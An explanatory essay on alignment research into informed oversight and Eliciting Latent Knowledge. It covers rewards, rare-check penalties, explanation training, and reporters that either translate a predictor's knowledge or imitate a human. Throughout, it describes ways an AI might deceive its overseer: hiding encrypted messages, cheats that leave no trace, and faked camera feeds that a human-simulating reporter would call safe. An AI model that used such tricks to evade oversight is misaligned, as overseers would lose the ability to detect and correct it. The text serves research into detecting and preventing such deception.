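B had a different difficulty in Arbital's Sudoku example, where the unfinished grid was good but B couldn't see that it was. Arbital has a similar example with a one-way function, in which A gets a high utility for a string that equals O(111x) for some x. A can show that it has done well by handing over x, and has every reason to do so. A comment on the Arbital entry contrasts these cases with the hidden message, where there is a short proof that a picture is bad but none that it is good. An agent that really did flip coins can't prove that it did. The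 commenter adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, and that the question is how to elicit the negative ones. A has an obvious motive to reveal facts that raise its score, but would need another incentive to report facts that lower it.

### Rewarding unpredictability

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* tries to extend rewarding randomness to tasks where the output also has to be good. Its starting point is that many outputs look equally good to B, so A can pick any of them, including a bad one. If A had to spread its choices evenly over all the outputs that look good, it would pick bad ones only in proportion to their share of those outputs.

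The proposal therefore scores the whole distribution d from which A draws its outputs. In simplified form, A maximises

E[B(y)] + λH(d),

where E[B(y)] is the average score, H(d) is the *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, and λ sets how much unpredictability counts. A source that picks evenly among 2ᵏ strings has k bits of entropy. Because of the entropy term, the problem has a single best distribution, which favours high-scoring outputs without settling on one of them.

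The oracle game shows why this is attractive. There are 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 binary digits, and about one in 2²⁰ passes the test, so about 2¹⁸⁰ strings pass. At most 2¹⁶⁰ of those are cheats. An agent that picked uniformly at random from the passing strings would output a cheat at most about once in a million tries.

Christiano replied that a real agent has limited computing power and would not find this optimum. It might instead output O(zxx) for a random z, which has up to 160 bits of entropy, against 180 for the honest ideal, and takes one query instead of a million. In principle B could reward the extra 20 bits, but it would have to measure them first. Looking for repeated outputs is impractical, since even the cheating strategy would produce about 2⁸⁰ outputs before two were likely to match. Christiano considered training a second model to estimate how likely A was to produce each output.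 But that model could not tell good actions from bad ones, for the same reason that B can't, so it could not penalise A for producing only bad ones.

The post's author suggested building the agent out of reversible steps so that the probability of each output could be calculated. Christiano objected that this would require being able to reconstruct A's entire computation from its output, which might avoid the hard cases of informed oversight rather than solve them. The author proposed letting A keep some leftover information, at a penalty, but agreed that this would not work for the one-way function.

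Christiano also doubted that the optimum would be good in general. Cheats are rare among the passing strings in the oracle game, but in other problems flawed plans may outnumber sound ones, because a sound plan may have to get every step right, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in the others. If a thousand flawed plans look good for every sound one, an agent that chooses uniformly at random among them will nearly always choose a flawed plan. The author accepted that someone would have to design each problem so that the favoured distribution was desirable.

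### Rare checks and heavy penalties

Another approach leaves the output unchanged and deters cheating with penalties. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes that B check for forbidden actions using a method that has even a small chance of catching them, and impose a penalty inversely proportional to that chance. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishment must become more severe as it becomes less certain.

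Suppose the teacher picks one of the 10,000 books at random for each essay and compares it with the essay. A copied essay gets 9 points unless she picks the book it was copied from, in which case the penalty is 100,000 points. The expected reward for copying is now about 9 − 100,000/10,000 = −1, while an original essay still gets 6. The teacher checks one book per essay instead of 10,000, and an agent that understands the rules will write its own essay.

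In the oracle game, Saunders has B pick a random string and test whether it is the z behind A's answer. The same arithmetic applies, but the penalty has to be more than 10⁴⁸ times the reward. Even if B had run a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe, its chance of catching a single cheat would be less than one in 10²¹. The penalty would have to deter A even though A had never received it and almost certainly never would. Saunders states that the method assumes an agent that models the rewards correctly.

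The method has side effects when A is unsure whether it is breaking the rules. An essay may resemble a book that A has never read, and an essay on Shakespeare may resemble five such books. Under the teacher's scheme, the expected penalty is 10 points for one resemblance and 50 for five. Saunders points out that A would therefore rather write about an obscure blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. A would also prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect. B could correct for this by adjusting each penalty to the true chance of detection, but Saunders concedes that this chance is hard to work out and that B might have to use a lower bound.

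B also needs a list of things to check at random. For plagiarism, B can use a library's books, but no such list exists for misconduct in general. Saunders suggests sampling places in a record of A's memory, or sampling from all possible pieces of advice up to some length. Most of that advice would be gibberish, and he warns that some of it might convince B that safe actions are forbidden.

### Whether the agent has to know that the action is bad

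A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent expects it, but training can also discourage behaviour that the agent does not understand. If the essay writer copied a million essays, the teacher's random checks would catch about a hundred, and training on those penalties could make copying less common even if nothing in the program represented a rule against it. In the oracle game, A would never receive a penalty, so its behaviour would depend entirely on what it understood.

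The essay writer may not understand that it is copying. It needs the book's content in some form to reproduce it, but it may have learned only that certain sentences get high grades, without representing them as somebody else's work. It is then unclear what it would mean for it to expect a copied essay to be worth 0. Arbital's condition for good rewards compares the score A expects with the utility A expects, and A may have no expectation about the utility.

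An agent is much less likely to encrypt a message by accident. It needs a message to send, and it has to encrypt it with C's key and put the result where C will look. Even so, it does not need to represent the message as forbidden. Because B scores all the pictures alike, the scores give A no reason to start sending messages or to stop. The motive to start has to come from somewhere else, such as a goal that A acquired in training.

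In the oracle game, by contrast, rewards alone could produce the cheat. Training might instill a fixed procedure: write down 160 random digits, add the input twice, query the oracle and output the answer. An agent that follows this procedure may have no internal representation of the rule that makes the answer worthless. But it has z while it is working, and anyone who obtains z can expose the cheat with one query.

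## Training the agent to explain its actions

In 2016 Christiano considered four ways to get such evidence from an agent, each of which has a different problem. The overseer could read the agent's computation, or a separate model could read it and explain it to the overseer. The agent could also be trained to explain itself, either with one reward for both its action and its explanation or with separate training for each.

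### Reading the computation

In the oracle game, this would mean reading z from A's memory. A commenter on Saunders's penalty scheme pointed out that for essays, a reliable record of the books A consulted would be enough, because the overseer could read only those. If A opened twelve books, comparing them with the essay would take 24 hours instead of 20,000.

But the commenter added that the informed oversight problem allows for an agent whose internals are opaque to B, even when B is more capable. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the tools available in 2016 for looking inside such systems. One, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single decision to show which features of the input mattered most. Used on a copied essay, it might show that the agent responded to the word "Hamlet" in the question, which doesn't tell the teacher which book to look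 at. Other systems are designed to be readable, such as the short lists of rules that Letham and colleagues generated for medical predictions, but nobody knows how to write essays with a short list of rules. Taylor and colleagues called more transparent systems a good first step, but the work so far had not dealt with systems capable enough to manipulate their supervisors or get round their checks.

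### A separate explainer

If B can't interpret A's network, another model might be able to explain it. This explainer would take A's internal state as input and write an explanation for B, and training would reward it for how much the explanation helped B. Because the explainer's reward would not depend on A's score, training would give it no incentive to hide problems with A's actions.

Christiano's concern with this was that training had shaped A's internal state to produce actions that score well, not to help an explainer. To copy a book, the agent needs the book's sentences, but it doesn't need the title or need to store anything in a form that another model can easily find. The explainer may therefore have to be much more sophisticated than the agent, and in some cases A's internal state may not contain the fact that B needs.

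### One reward for acting and explaining

A can avoid this difficulty if it writes the explanation itself, because training can then shape its internal state for both jobs. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes Christiano's version, in which the agent chooses an action and an explanation together to maximise

B + λ·Info,

where B is the overseer's score for the action, Info measures how much the explanation tells the overseer about it, and λ sets how much explaining counts.

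Suppose an original essay scores 0.9. Its author has nothing to disclose, so Info is 0. If the author copies an essay and discloses the sources, it scores 0.2 because the teacher knows it was copied, but Info is 1. If the author copies an essay and hides the sources, it scores 0.9 and Info is 0.

| Essay | B | Info | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
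| Copied, sources declared | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Copied, sources hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At λ = 0.5, an agent that copies earns more reward by hiding it. At λ = 1, copying and disclosing it earns the most reward, so the agent will copy on purpose to have something to disclose. The switch comes at λ = 0.7, the amount by which disclosure lowers the score. At every λ, a hidden copy earns the same reward as an original essay, so the reward never favours honest work.

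Adjusting the numbers does not break the tie. If B gave credit for a statement that the essay was original, the agent could attach the same statement to a copy. If B assumed that half of all essays without declared sources were copies, it would score each of them 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. Confessing would then be worthwhile for the agent if λ were 0.35 or higher, but the original essay and the hidden copy would still get the same score.

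No single λ is right for every offence, either. Suppose confessing to a stolen joke lowers the score by only 0.1 and is as informative as confessing to a stolen essay. If λ is 0.8, just high enough to get the agent to admit copying an essay, the agent gains a net 0.7 by putting a stolen joke into an original essay and admitting it.

### Separate training for action and explanation

Adding the two scores together causes the conflict, so Christiano also considered keeping them separate. The part of the network that chooses the action would be trained only on the *gradient* of B (the direction of change that raises B fastest), and the part that writes the explanation would be trained only on the gradient of Info.

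With the figures above, this looks like a solution. When the essay is a copy, the explaining part gets 1 for declaring the sources and 0 for hiding them, and it loses nothing when B's score falls. If B reads the explanation before scoring, the acting part gets 0.2 for a copy and 0.9 for original work, so the agent writes its own essays.

That depends on the explaining part being able to tell that the essay is a copy, which raises the same problem as using a separate explainer. The acting part learns only from B's score, so nothing encourages it to leave the book's title where the explaining part can find it. Training may even discourage it from doing so. If some ways of copying leave traces that the explaining part can read and others don't, the traceable ones will score 0.2 and the untraceable ones 0.9, so training will favour the untraceable ones.

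If the Info gradient changes the layers that both parts share, it can also affect which essay the agent writes, so the agent can again raise Info by writing essays that contain something to disclose.

### What a report would have to cover

Taylor and colleagues put the same idea in terms of an action a and a report r. They ask how to train a system on a mixed objective that rewards both an action the overseer rates highly given the reporting mechanism and a report the overseer finds informative given the action. They also ask what kind of thing r should be, which has to be settled before choosing λ. A list of books would be enough to reveal plagiarism, but it has no place for the random numbers that would expose a hidden message. If the system can also misbehave in a third way that nobody has thought of, it is unclear what space of reports would be open-ended enough to reveal all three.

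Free text could describe any offence, but B would have to judge how informative it was, and judging a long text is the problem B started with. At MIRI's 2016 talk, an audience member raised a similar point, asking whether the report would be open to the same concerns as the story. To some extent it would, because an agent could bury the one book it copied in a list of 500 that it merely mentions, or hide a message in the report itself. But a report has an advantage over a story because it can point to evidence that B can check, such as the title of a book. If the report leaves the title out, the teacher can't make that check.

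### Paying only for new information

By May 2017 Saunders had posted three short proposals on informed oversight. In *Generalizing Explanations*, he changes B + λ·Info in two ways. First, B scores the action before reading its explanation, but uses everything it learned from earlier explanations. Second, Info rewards only information that B could not have inferred from what it had already learned.

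The first time the agent copies an essay and explains how, B scores the essay 0.9, because it has not yet read the explanation, and then adds 0.5 for the explanation (again using λ = 0.5). The total is 1.4, compared with 0.9 if the agent had hidden its sources. If the agent tries the same thing again, B recognises it, scores the essay 0.2 and adds nothing for the explanation, so original work, at 0.9, is now the better choice. The same thing happens at any λ above zero, so λ does not need to be tuned.

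An agent that planned ahead might hold back its tricks and reveal them slowly. Saunders rules this out by treating each action as a separate episode, so that the agent has no incentive to save a trick for later reward.

The scheme works only if B learns about more than one action from an explanation. If B learns only the title of one copied book, the agent can still collect 1.4 for each of the library's 10,000 books. Saunders wants explanations that let the overseer recognise a class of actions, or change the agent so that it stops taking them. B could help by watching for similar strategies, or by searching traces of the agent's computation for signs that accompanied the strategy B has just learned about.

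Saunders lists three weaknesses. First, training becomes harder because the agent gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once. Second, an agent may be able to carry out a deception well before it can explain it, and in the meantime nobody can tell that anything is wrong. Third, the scheme does not help with deceptions whose explanations do not generalise, such as hidden messages. Even if an agent describes its encryption method completely and reveals the random numbers it used for one picture, B will be no better at spotting the message in the next picture.

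Another drawback is that the scheme rewards the agent for carrying out each deception at least once, so that B can learn from it. A teacher can tolerate one copied essay, but if the agent is guarding a vault, the first deception could lose the owner's only diamond.

### A toy model

In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders describes a small version of the problem that someone could build from ordinary neural networks. An agent receives some data and has to produce a censored copy that stays as close as possible to the original but doesn't let anyone predict one sensitive fact. The data might be job applications, and the sensitive fact the applicant's sex. The overseer gets a batch of censored applications with the sex marked on half of them, and tries to predict it for the other half. The agent gets more reward the worse the overseer does.

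Saunders gives the agent a second goal so that it has something to conceal. It must keep the sensitive fact in the censored copy, where a network of its own can still extract it. The agent can use gradients to tune the copy to its own network, but it has no gradients for the overseer's. Saunders expected the agent to find a code that its own network could decode easily and the overseer's could not, though he thought this might depend on how much weight each goal had.

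The agent's network can also serve as the explanation. An overseer with a copy of it could run it on the censored applications and see how much they still reveal. The agent decides how honest to be by choosing how much random noise to add to the parameters of the copy it hands over. The copy works perfectly without noise and becomes useless with enough of it. An experimenter could therefore measure the overseer's disadvantage by the gap between the two networks' predictions, and the agent's honesty by the amount of noise.

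The design avoids the difficulty with the separate explainer, because an overseer can run the network without understanding it. However, most agents would not contain such a convenient part. The only commenter on the *Proposal* liked it as a more feasible form of hidden message for networks to discover, but thought that useful oversight from copies of the agent's network would require further advances in transparency.

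The toy model seems never to have been run. Saunders's proposal gives his expectations but no results, and none of his later forum posts as William_S has a title that suggests an experiment with it. He could have run it without publishing, or someone else could have run it. By 2018 he was writing about amplification. At OpenAI, where he worked from 2021 to 2024, he helped develop critiques, in which language models spot mistakes in other language models, and then a method that uses a language model to explain features inside language models. This method is similar in form to the separate explainer of 2016.

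### Penalties that the agent never meets

The third proposal, "improbable oversight", combines rare checks with heavy penalties. If copying gains the agent 1 unit of reward and the check catches one in 1,000 copied essays, the penalty must be above 1,000 units to deter copying.

Saunders also describes a version with reports, which penalises an action only if some other explanation makes the action look worse than the agent's own report did. This breaks the tie that no λ could break, and original work scores highest without any reward for informativeness. An original essay has nothing to expose, so it still scores 0.9. A copy that declares its sources looks no worse after the check, so it still scores 0.2. A copy that hides its sources has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a penalty of, say, 1,000, so its expected score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

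An agent that learns from rewards has to discover these expected values through experience. If it copies 200 essays, the chance that it is never caught is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. In that case, it has only ever been rewarded for copying. The main objection in the discussion of Saunders's proposal was that if the chance of a successful check is below one in a billion, no penalty will occur in training, and the agent will turn out the same as if B had never checked.

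According to the objector's formula, the agent needs about Var/ε² examples to estimate an action's average reward to within ε, where Var is the variance of the reward. With a penalty of 2,000, copying has an average reward of 1 − 2 = −1 and a variance of about 4,000, so the agent needs roughly 4,000 copied essays to tell that the average is below zero. A penalty of 100,000 reduces this to about 1,000, the average number it takes to get caught once, and larger penalties don't reduce it further.

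The reply was that an agent able to work out how B sets its rewards would never have to experience a penalty. The objector answered that reinforcement learning agents acquire their goals only through training, so the penalties have to appear at some point during training. Trainers could show the agent made-up cases of plagiarism with penalties attached, but it might then learn only that the methods in those examples are penalized. That would not help against a new way of hiding messages, which nobody could have included in the examples.

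Another idea in the discussion was to let the agent ask, during training, whether a given piece of advice to the overseer would expose a given action. An agent that valued information properly would ask, and could learn the penalty for cheating without getting caught. The person who proposed this had not yet specified it exactly. In the oracle game, the useful question would be whether z exposes y, and asking it would give z to B.

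B could also improve its odds by reading A's memory. The objector thought this made the method mostly the same as Christiano's original one, and open to the same doubt about whether B could understand A's architecture. But detecting plagiarism one time in 1,000 is somewhat easier than detecting it 90 per cent of the time. So improbable oversight might still be useful to an overseer who can understand a little of the agent's computation, if the chance of detection is high enough for penalties to occur during training.

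### From explainer to reporter

ELK's reporter is built much like the separate explainer of 2016. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first working out what is happening and then turning the result into a video. The reporter is a second "head", an additional output that shares the first of these stages but produces answers instead of video. In both designs, one part of the machine reads another part's internal state, in the hope that this takes less work than reconstructing the facts from outside.

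The formal statement of ELK also allows both main ways of training an explainer. Researchers may train the whole system on a modified loss from the start, much as B + λ·Info trains one agent to do two jobs. They may also train the predictor first and then fine-tune it to answer questions, which is closer to adding an explainer to a finished agent.

The difficulty from 2016 remained in 2021. Christiano and colleagues observe that people who look inside a large language model recognise some of its structures but fail to recognise many others. Some of the computation in such models may have no short explanation, and the models may become harder to understand as they improve. ELK solutions are allowed to reshape the predictor's internal state to suit the reporter, but only if the predictor still predicts about as well with about the same compute.

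"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" introduces the possibility of a reporter that does not translate the predictor's internal state at all. Christiano and colleagues first consider training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault and tamper with the sensors only in ways that anyone would notice. A reporter that reads the predictor's picture of the room would get a perfect score in this training, and so would one that takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

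Christiano's worry in 2016 was that the explainer might be unable to find the answer, while ELK's reporter may be able to find it but get no more reward for using it than for imitating a person. Suppose that one number in the predictor's state plainly recorded whether the diamond was in the room. An explainer could look it up, which would resolve the 2016 worry, but a reporter that imitates a person would still get a perfect score. The two problems are not quite independent, because a state that is easy to read makes honest reporting simpler, which might make training more likely to produce an honest reporter.

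The 2016 reward looks better than ELK's in this respect. An explainer that told the overseer only what the overseer already believed would get no reward for Info, whereas a reporter that did the same would get full reward on the easy questions. But rewarding information works only if the overseer can tell real information from invention. The teacher can check a title against the library, but the vault's owner can't check an explainer's claim that the diamond is gone when the camera still shows it. If she rewards any explanation that changes her mind, the explainer will learn to make up thefts. ELK rewards accurate answers instead, but the people training the reporter have correct answers only to questions they could have answered themselves.

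The training incentives also differ. An agent trained to maximise B + λ·Info scores lower if it reveals its own bad actions. ELK's predictor gets no reward for a video that looks good, because its loss depends only on whether its predictions come true. In that respect ELK resembles the remedy that trains action and explanation separately, since revealing a theft does not raise the reporter's loss and the predictor has no incentive to make a theft hard to read. The search that picks the plans can still select a harmful one if the reporter answers as a deceived person would.

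ELK also partly answers the question of what a report should cover. Taylor and colleagues needed a report format that could include offences nobody had thought of. In ELK, the report is a reply to a question, and the owner can ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room. She does not have to name a method of faking the video, so the question covers every method, including ones she has never imagined. An offence that left the video accurate, such as a hidden message, would need a separate question. Asking about the video protects the diamond only if training produces a reporter that reads the predictor's internal model of the room.

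## How a reporter can pass training and still mislead

Whether training produces such a reporter depends on how the predictor makes its predictions and how people arrive at the answers used as training data. Christiano and colleagues make the simple assumption that the predictor and the people each reason using a Bayes net.

### One vault, two Bayes nets

A *Bayes net* is a diagram that uses arrows to show what depends on what. Each node stands for something that could turn out in more than one way, such as whether a thief takes the diamond. An arrow runs from the theft to the video because what the camera shows depends on whether a theft happens. The net also lists how likely each of a node's outcomes is, given the outcomes of the nodes whose arrows point to it.

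*Inference* in a Bayes net means observing some nodes and working out how likely the others are. Suppose a person thinks that thieves get the diamond in 100 of every 1,000 attempts, and that in 1 of those 100 thefts they also fake the picture. If she sees a diamond on the video, she can rule out the 99 thefts that would have been visible. That leaves 900 attempts in which the diamond is safe and 1 in which the picture is fake, so she thinks the diamond is safe with probability 900/901, or about 99.9 per cent.

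The predictor's net may contain nodes that the person's net lacks. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the planned actions, infers everything else, and outputs the second part of the video. If its net has a node for the camera's wiring, and the actions would feed the camera a recording, it can assign a probability near 1 to the picture being fake. It still predicts a diamond on the screen, but the tampering has to appear somewhere in the probabilities that led to this prediction. The reporter has to link those probabilities to the nodes in the person's net.

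Real networks are unlikely to be this tidy. Christiano and colleagues still think the case is a fair test, because a network could plausibly reason this way about some things, and they want a method that works in every plausible case. They also find it hard to see why a reporter that worked with a messy predictor would fail with a tidy one. Messiness might change how large a predictor has to be before a method breaks down, but they do not expect it to make honest reporting easier.

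### The direct translator and the human simulator

The desired reporter is the *direct translator*, which computes the value of each node in the person's net from the predictor's nodes. For example, the person may have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator finds the points that contain the diamond, checks which of the person's locations they belong to, and sets her node to match. It then answers the question from the same nodes she would use. If the predictor's nodes put the diamond in a robber's bag, the translator answers that it is gone, whatever the video shows.

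Nobody can say in general what these functions should be, or prove that they always exist. The intuition is that both nets predict well because their parts correspond to things in the world, so it should be possible to map the predictor's nodes to the world, and the world to the person's nodes.

The *human simulator* takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part from the predictor. It runs the person's inference on them and answers from the result. When the picture is fake, it answers that the diamond is safe with probability 99.9 per cent, because that is what the person would conclude.

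Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 scenes that people fully understand. Both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly, so training does not favor either one. A stronger AI then proposes 100 new plans, 5 of which tamper with the camera in ways nobody could detect. The translator reports the tampering in those 5 if the predictor has represented it, while the simulator reports that all 5 are safe.

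The search chooses the plan most likely to get a reassuring answer, so it can favour a bad plan even when only five in a hundred are bad. Suppose the best genuine defence fails visibly one time in fifty. It has a 98 per cent chance of getting a reassuring answer from the simulator, while a tampering plan has nearly a 100 per cent chance. The search will therefore choose tampering, even if only one plan in a million does it. With the direct translator, tampering gets no reassuring answer, so the search chooses the defence that works 98 per cent of the time.

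### Wrong answers in the training data

The simulator and the translator tie at 1,000 only if people's answers are all correct. If 10 are wrong, the simulator repeats those mistakes and still scores 1,000. The translator gives the true answers and scores 990, so training favours the simulator.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of MIRI's agenda, had focused on this danger in an Arbital entry called *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. If a person labels the training cases by pressing a button, the best predictor of the labels must model the person, since the person is part of what causes them. Christiano and colleagues regard his example as essentially the human simulator, but they think errors in the data are easier to handle than the tie that remains when the data has none.

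One proposed remedy is to count an answer as wrong only when people can name another answer that is unambiguously better. If the people who gave the 10 wrong answers had been unsure about 7 of them, the translator would lose 3 points instead of 10. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be mistaken, so that people withhold judgement more often. Trainers could also look for the few examples that have an unusually large effect on which reporter they get, and recheck or discard them.

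The more data the reporter needs, the lower the error rate in people's answers must be. If 10,000 examples are enough to train it, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would usually leave no errors. With a billion examples, the error rate would need to be about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think even this may be achievable if people answer only when they are very confident. But even with no errors in the data, a reporter that predicts what a human would say would score as well in training as one that answers honestly.

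### Letting the operator write the answers

Trainers could break the tie by adding scenes that the simulated person would get wrong. This requires someone who knows what happened even when an observer can't tell. A trusted human could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the correct answers.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and bases her plan on number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. If observers each think of three weaknesses at random, only 3 in 100 of them will check number 9.

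Suppose trainers add 200 scenes in which the operator fools the observer. A reporter that simulates the observer now scores 1,000 out of 1,200. The translator scores 1,200 if the predictor detects every trick, and a little less if it misses some.

A better simulator can match the translator's score of 1,200. It can do the best inference possible in the human net, rather than copy one observer's train of thought. This might mean checking all 100 weaknesses, and it will find number 9. It may miss a trick that the predictor also misses, but the translator gets those scenes wrong too, so they don't help distinguish the simulator from the translator.

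The improved simulator still fails when an attack depends on something missing from the human net. Christiano and colleagues imagine a plan that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands. An operator who carried out this plan would probably have found it by accident and would be as surprised as the observer, so she couldn't have supplied the training example that would have exposed the simulator.

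### Giving people a better model

If AI assistants helped extend the human net, the operator could devise tricks that a simulator using the old net would get wrong. But a simulator using the extended net would match her answers again, and it would still miss any tampering that depends on what gradient descent has learned more efficiently than people could.

*Imitative generalisation* is a proposal to use the same kind of search on the human net. It trains a model to predict how people, with AI assistance, would make predictions after adopting each of many possible changes to that net. It then searches for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. If this works, people get the best net the search can find with the available compute, without having to discover it by inquiry. They can use it to operate the vault and answer questions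 about what happened.

In the worst case, the best new net has no "diamond" or "robber" nodes, instead of keeping them and adding the behaviour of transistors as hoped. It predicts the video extremely well, but the people using it can't say whether the diamond is in the room, because nothing in it is recognisably a diamond. They can only answer questions about the video itself. This counterexample is called *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world.

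The net might also keep a node labelled "diamond" but change what it represents. That could be worse, because people might keep using the node to answer questions without noticing the change. Suppose the old node meant a particular stone in the vault, and the new one means anything that produces the same pattern of light at the camera. The two nodes have the same value in ordinary scenes, but they differ if someone takes the stone and tapes a photograph of it over the lens.

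Christiano and colleagues worry most about AI models with messy reasoning that people would not recognise as abstractions at all. A tidier model might predict the distant future from principles about societies that never mention what any individual believes. They do not expect the mismatch between human and AI thinking to look like a scientific revolution, with people thinking in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of vibrating strings, and they think such a case would be relatively easy to translate.

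People could study the new net directly, but they would still have to tell a correct translation from a merely plausible one. Better data leaves them with the problem they started with, although they now have a good model of the world.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that this mismatch accounted for 5 to 50 per cent of ELK's remaining difficulty. They were unsure partly because a predictor may also do its own learning or planning internally, which could create further problems.

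### Penalties on the reporter's workings

If the simulator and the translator give the same answers in training, training has to look at something other than answers. The proposals add a penalty for some feature of how the reporter works, and training then minimises

wrong answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. When both reporters answer everything correctly, the one with the lower penalty wins at any λ above zero. Mistakes in the data make this harder. Suppose the translator's penalty is 40 and the simulator's is 60. At λ = 0.1, the translator has the lower total, 4 against 6. If 10 of the human answers are wrong, its total rises to 14 and the simulator wins. Raising λ to 1 makes the totals 50 and 60, so the translator wins again, but a heavy penalty may also favour a crude reporter that gets many easy questions wrong.

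#### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain a model of everything people believe about the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. The translator seems likely to be the simpler program, because it only needs to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. This is especially so if trainers build a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, since the translator then needs only a few concepts while the simulator still needs most of the human model.

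But the simulator's size depends on the human net, which stays the same as predictors grow, while the translator may need to become more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move across the grid.

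The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. For five kinds of object, that means 500 cells if each object has 100 cells, and 5 million if each has a million. The simulator only has to store rules for how the objects behave, and a rule such as "this one moves diagonally" hardly gets longer when the object gets bigger. For large enough objects, the translator is the more complex program, so the complexity penalty selects the simulator.

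Christiano and colleagues don't think this penalty would work alone, and they consider it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks. They keep the penalty to combine with others.

#### Computation time

The simulator must also do a lot of inference to answer even one question, while the translator might look the answer up. Penalizing the reporter's running time could therefore favor the translator.

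A very large predictor could make looking things up slow too. If its net had 10 trillion nodes, answering almost any question might require looking at a great many of them. But the simulator in these examples does the best inference it can, so its work may also grow as the scenes get harder. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and this may save more work as the predictor grows.

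This advantage disappears if the training scenes are too easy. Suppose reading the predictor's nodes takes the translator 1,000 units of computation, and the human inference needed for the training questions takes 100. The simulator then has the advantage, even if it would need a million units for some question that never comes up. Hard questions don't always help, either. The simulator might be unable to work out the contents of an encrypted message, but if the predictor can't decrypt the message either, the translator can't find the contents in the predictor's nodes.

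Trainers would need questions that take a lot of computation to answer by human inference but little to answer from the predictor, and the simulator must have no other shortcut. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might build such a dataset, and they found this approach much more promising than the earlier repairs to the data.

#### Reliance on late-computed variables

The predictor computes its final video last. The simulator needs that video, while the translator can read the nodes about the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. This penalty therefore counts all the computation needed to produce whatever the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If the penalty left out the reporter's own computation, a reporter could avoid it by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest itself.

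Suppose a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Much later, the picture tears and people can see that something is wrong. If the predictor works out the theft at step 60 and the tear at step 100, a translator can answer after step 60, but a simulator has to wait until step 100 to find out whether people will notice.

A more careful thief would tamper with the camera first, and take the diamond only if she were certain that nobody would ever find out. She finishes tampering at step 20. By then it is clear that people will go on believing the diamond is safe, but not yet whether she will steal it. A reporter can stop at step 20 and answer "safe", while the translator has to continue to step 60.

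Such a reporter looks for a quick proof that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without reducing accuracy, the penalty favors it.

The same counterexample gave Christiano and colleagues some hope, because a reporter that takes this shortcut may still need to translate when no shortcut is available. It would then contain the desired translator along with other tricks. They suggest using imitative generalisation to have people learn the parts of such a reporter separately, so they could keep the translator and drop the tricks. They put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this below 50 per cent.

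#### Working with many predictors

A translator depends on the details of one predictor. For example, it might find the diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, and it would produce nonsense in a predictor where those nodes meant something else. The simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it would work as well with any predictor that represents them in the same way.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the idea with the example of a man hired to translate Chinese. If you suspect that he is making up his translations, you can play him a recording in Klingon. If he translates it just as fluently, he was probably making up the Chinese translations too.

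To turn this into a penalty, the training procedure searches for a simpler predictor with which the reporter's answers would still look right. The penalty is the reporter's own complexity plus the difference in complexity between the real predictor and the simpler one. Suppose the real predictor has a complexity of 1,000. The translator has a complexity of 500 and works only with predictors whose complexity is at least 900, so its penalty is 500 + 100 = 600. The simulator has a complexity of only 300 but would work with a predictor whose complexity is 200, so its penalty is 300 + 800 = 1,100. Training therefore favors the translator, even though it is more complex than the simulator.

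A simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising the real predictor and giving nonsensical answers when attached to any other. A random spot check of the predictor before each answer is enough to tell them apart. Memorising a predictor of complexity 1,000 would raise the simulator's own complexity from 300 to about 1,300, so training would still favour the translator. But if the real predictor has a complexity of only 50, training would favour the simulator, because its complexity would be about 350 and the translator's would still be at least 500.

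A predictor can be simple to describe and still be difficult to translate. For example, a model that tracks every atom might apply a few physical laws repeatedly to an enormous number of nodes. It would also need a description of the atoms' initial state, including the atoms that make up people, and this could be long. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the length of that description is enough to make the method work, but they consider the question open. They see significant promise in the penalty when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which they think is the typical case.

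#### Inconsistency across inputs

A simulator's answers may each look reasonable but form a strange pattern together. Suppose two plans tamper with the camera in nearly the same way, but only one leaves a visible trace. A reporter that mentions tampering only for the plan that leaves a trace is probably describing what people can see.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a less obvious pattern, in which plans repeatedly access one place in the computer's memory. This can corrupt the memory next to it and eventually the camera. The predictor has learned this, and gives these plans a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance of genuinely defending the diamond. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. People can see the memory accesses but don't know that they matter, and would put both chances at 1 per cent.

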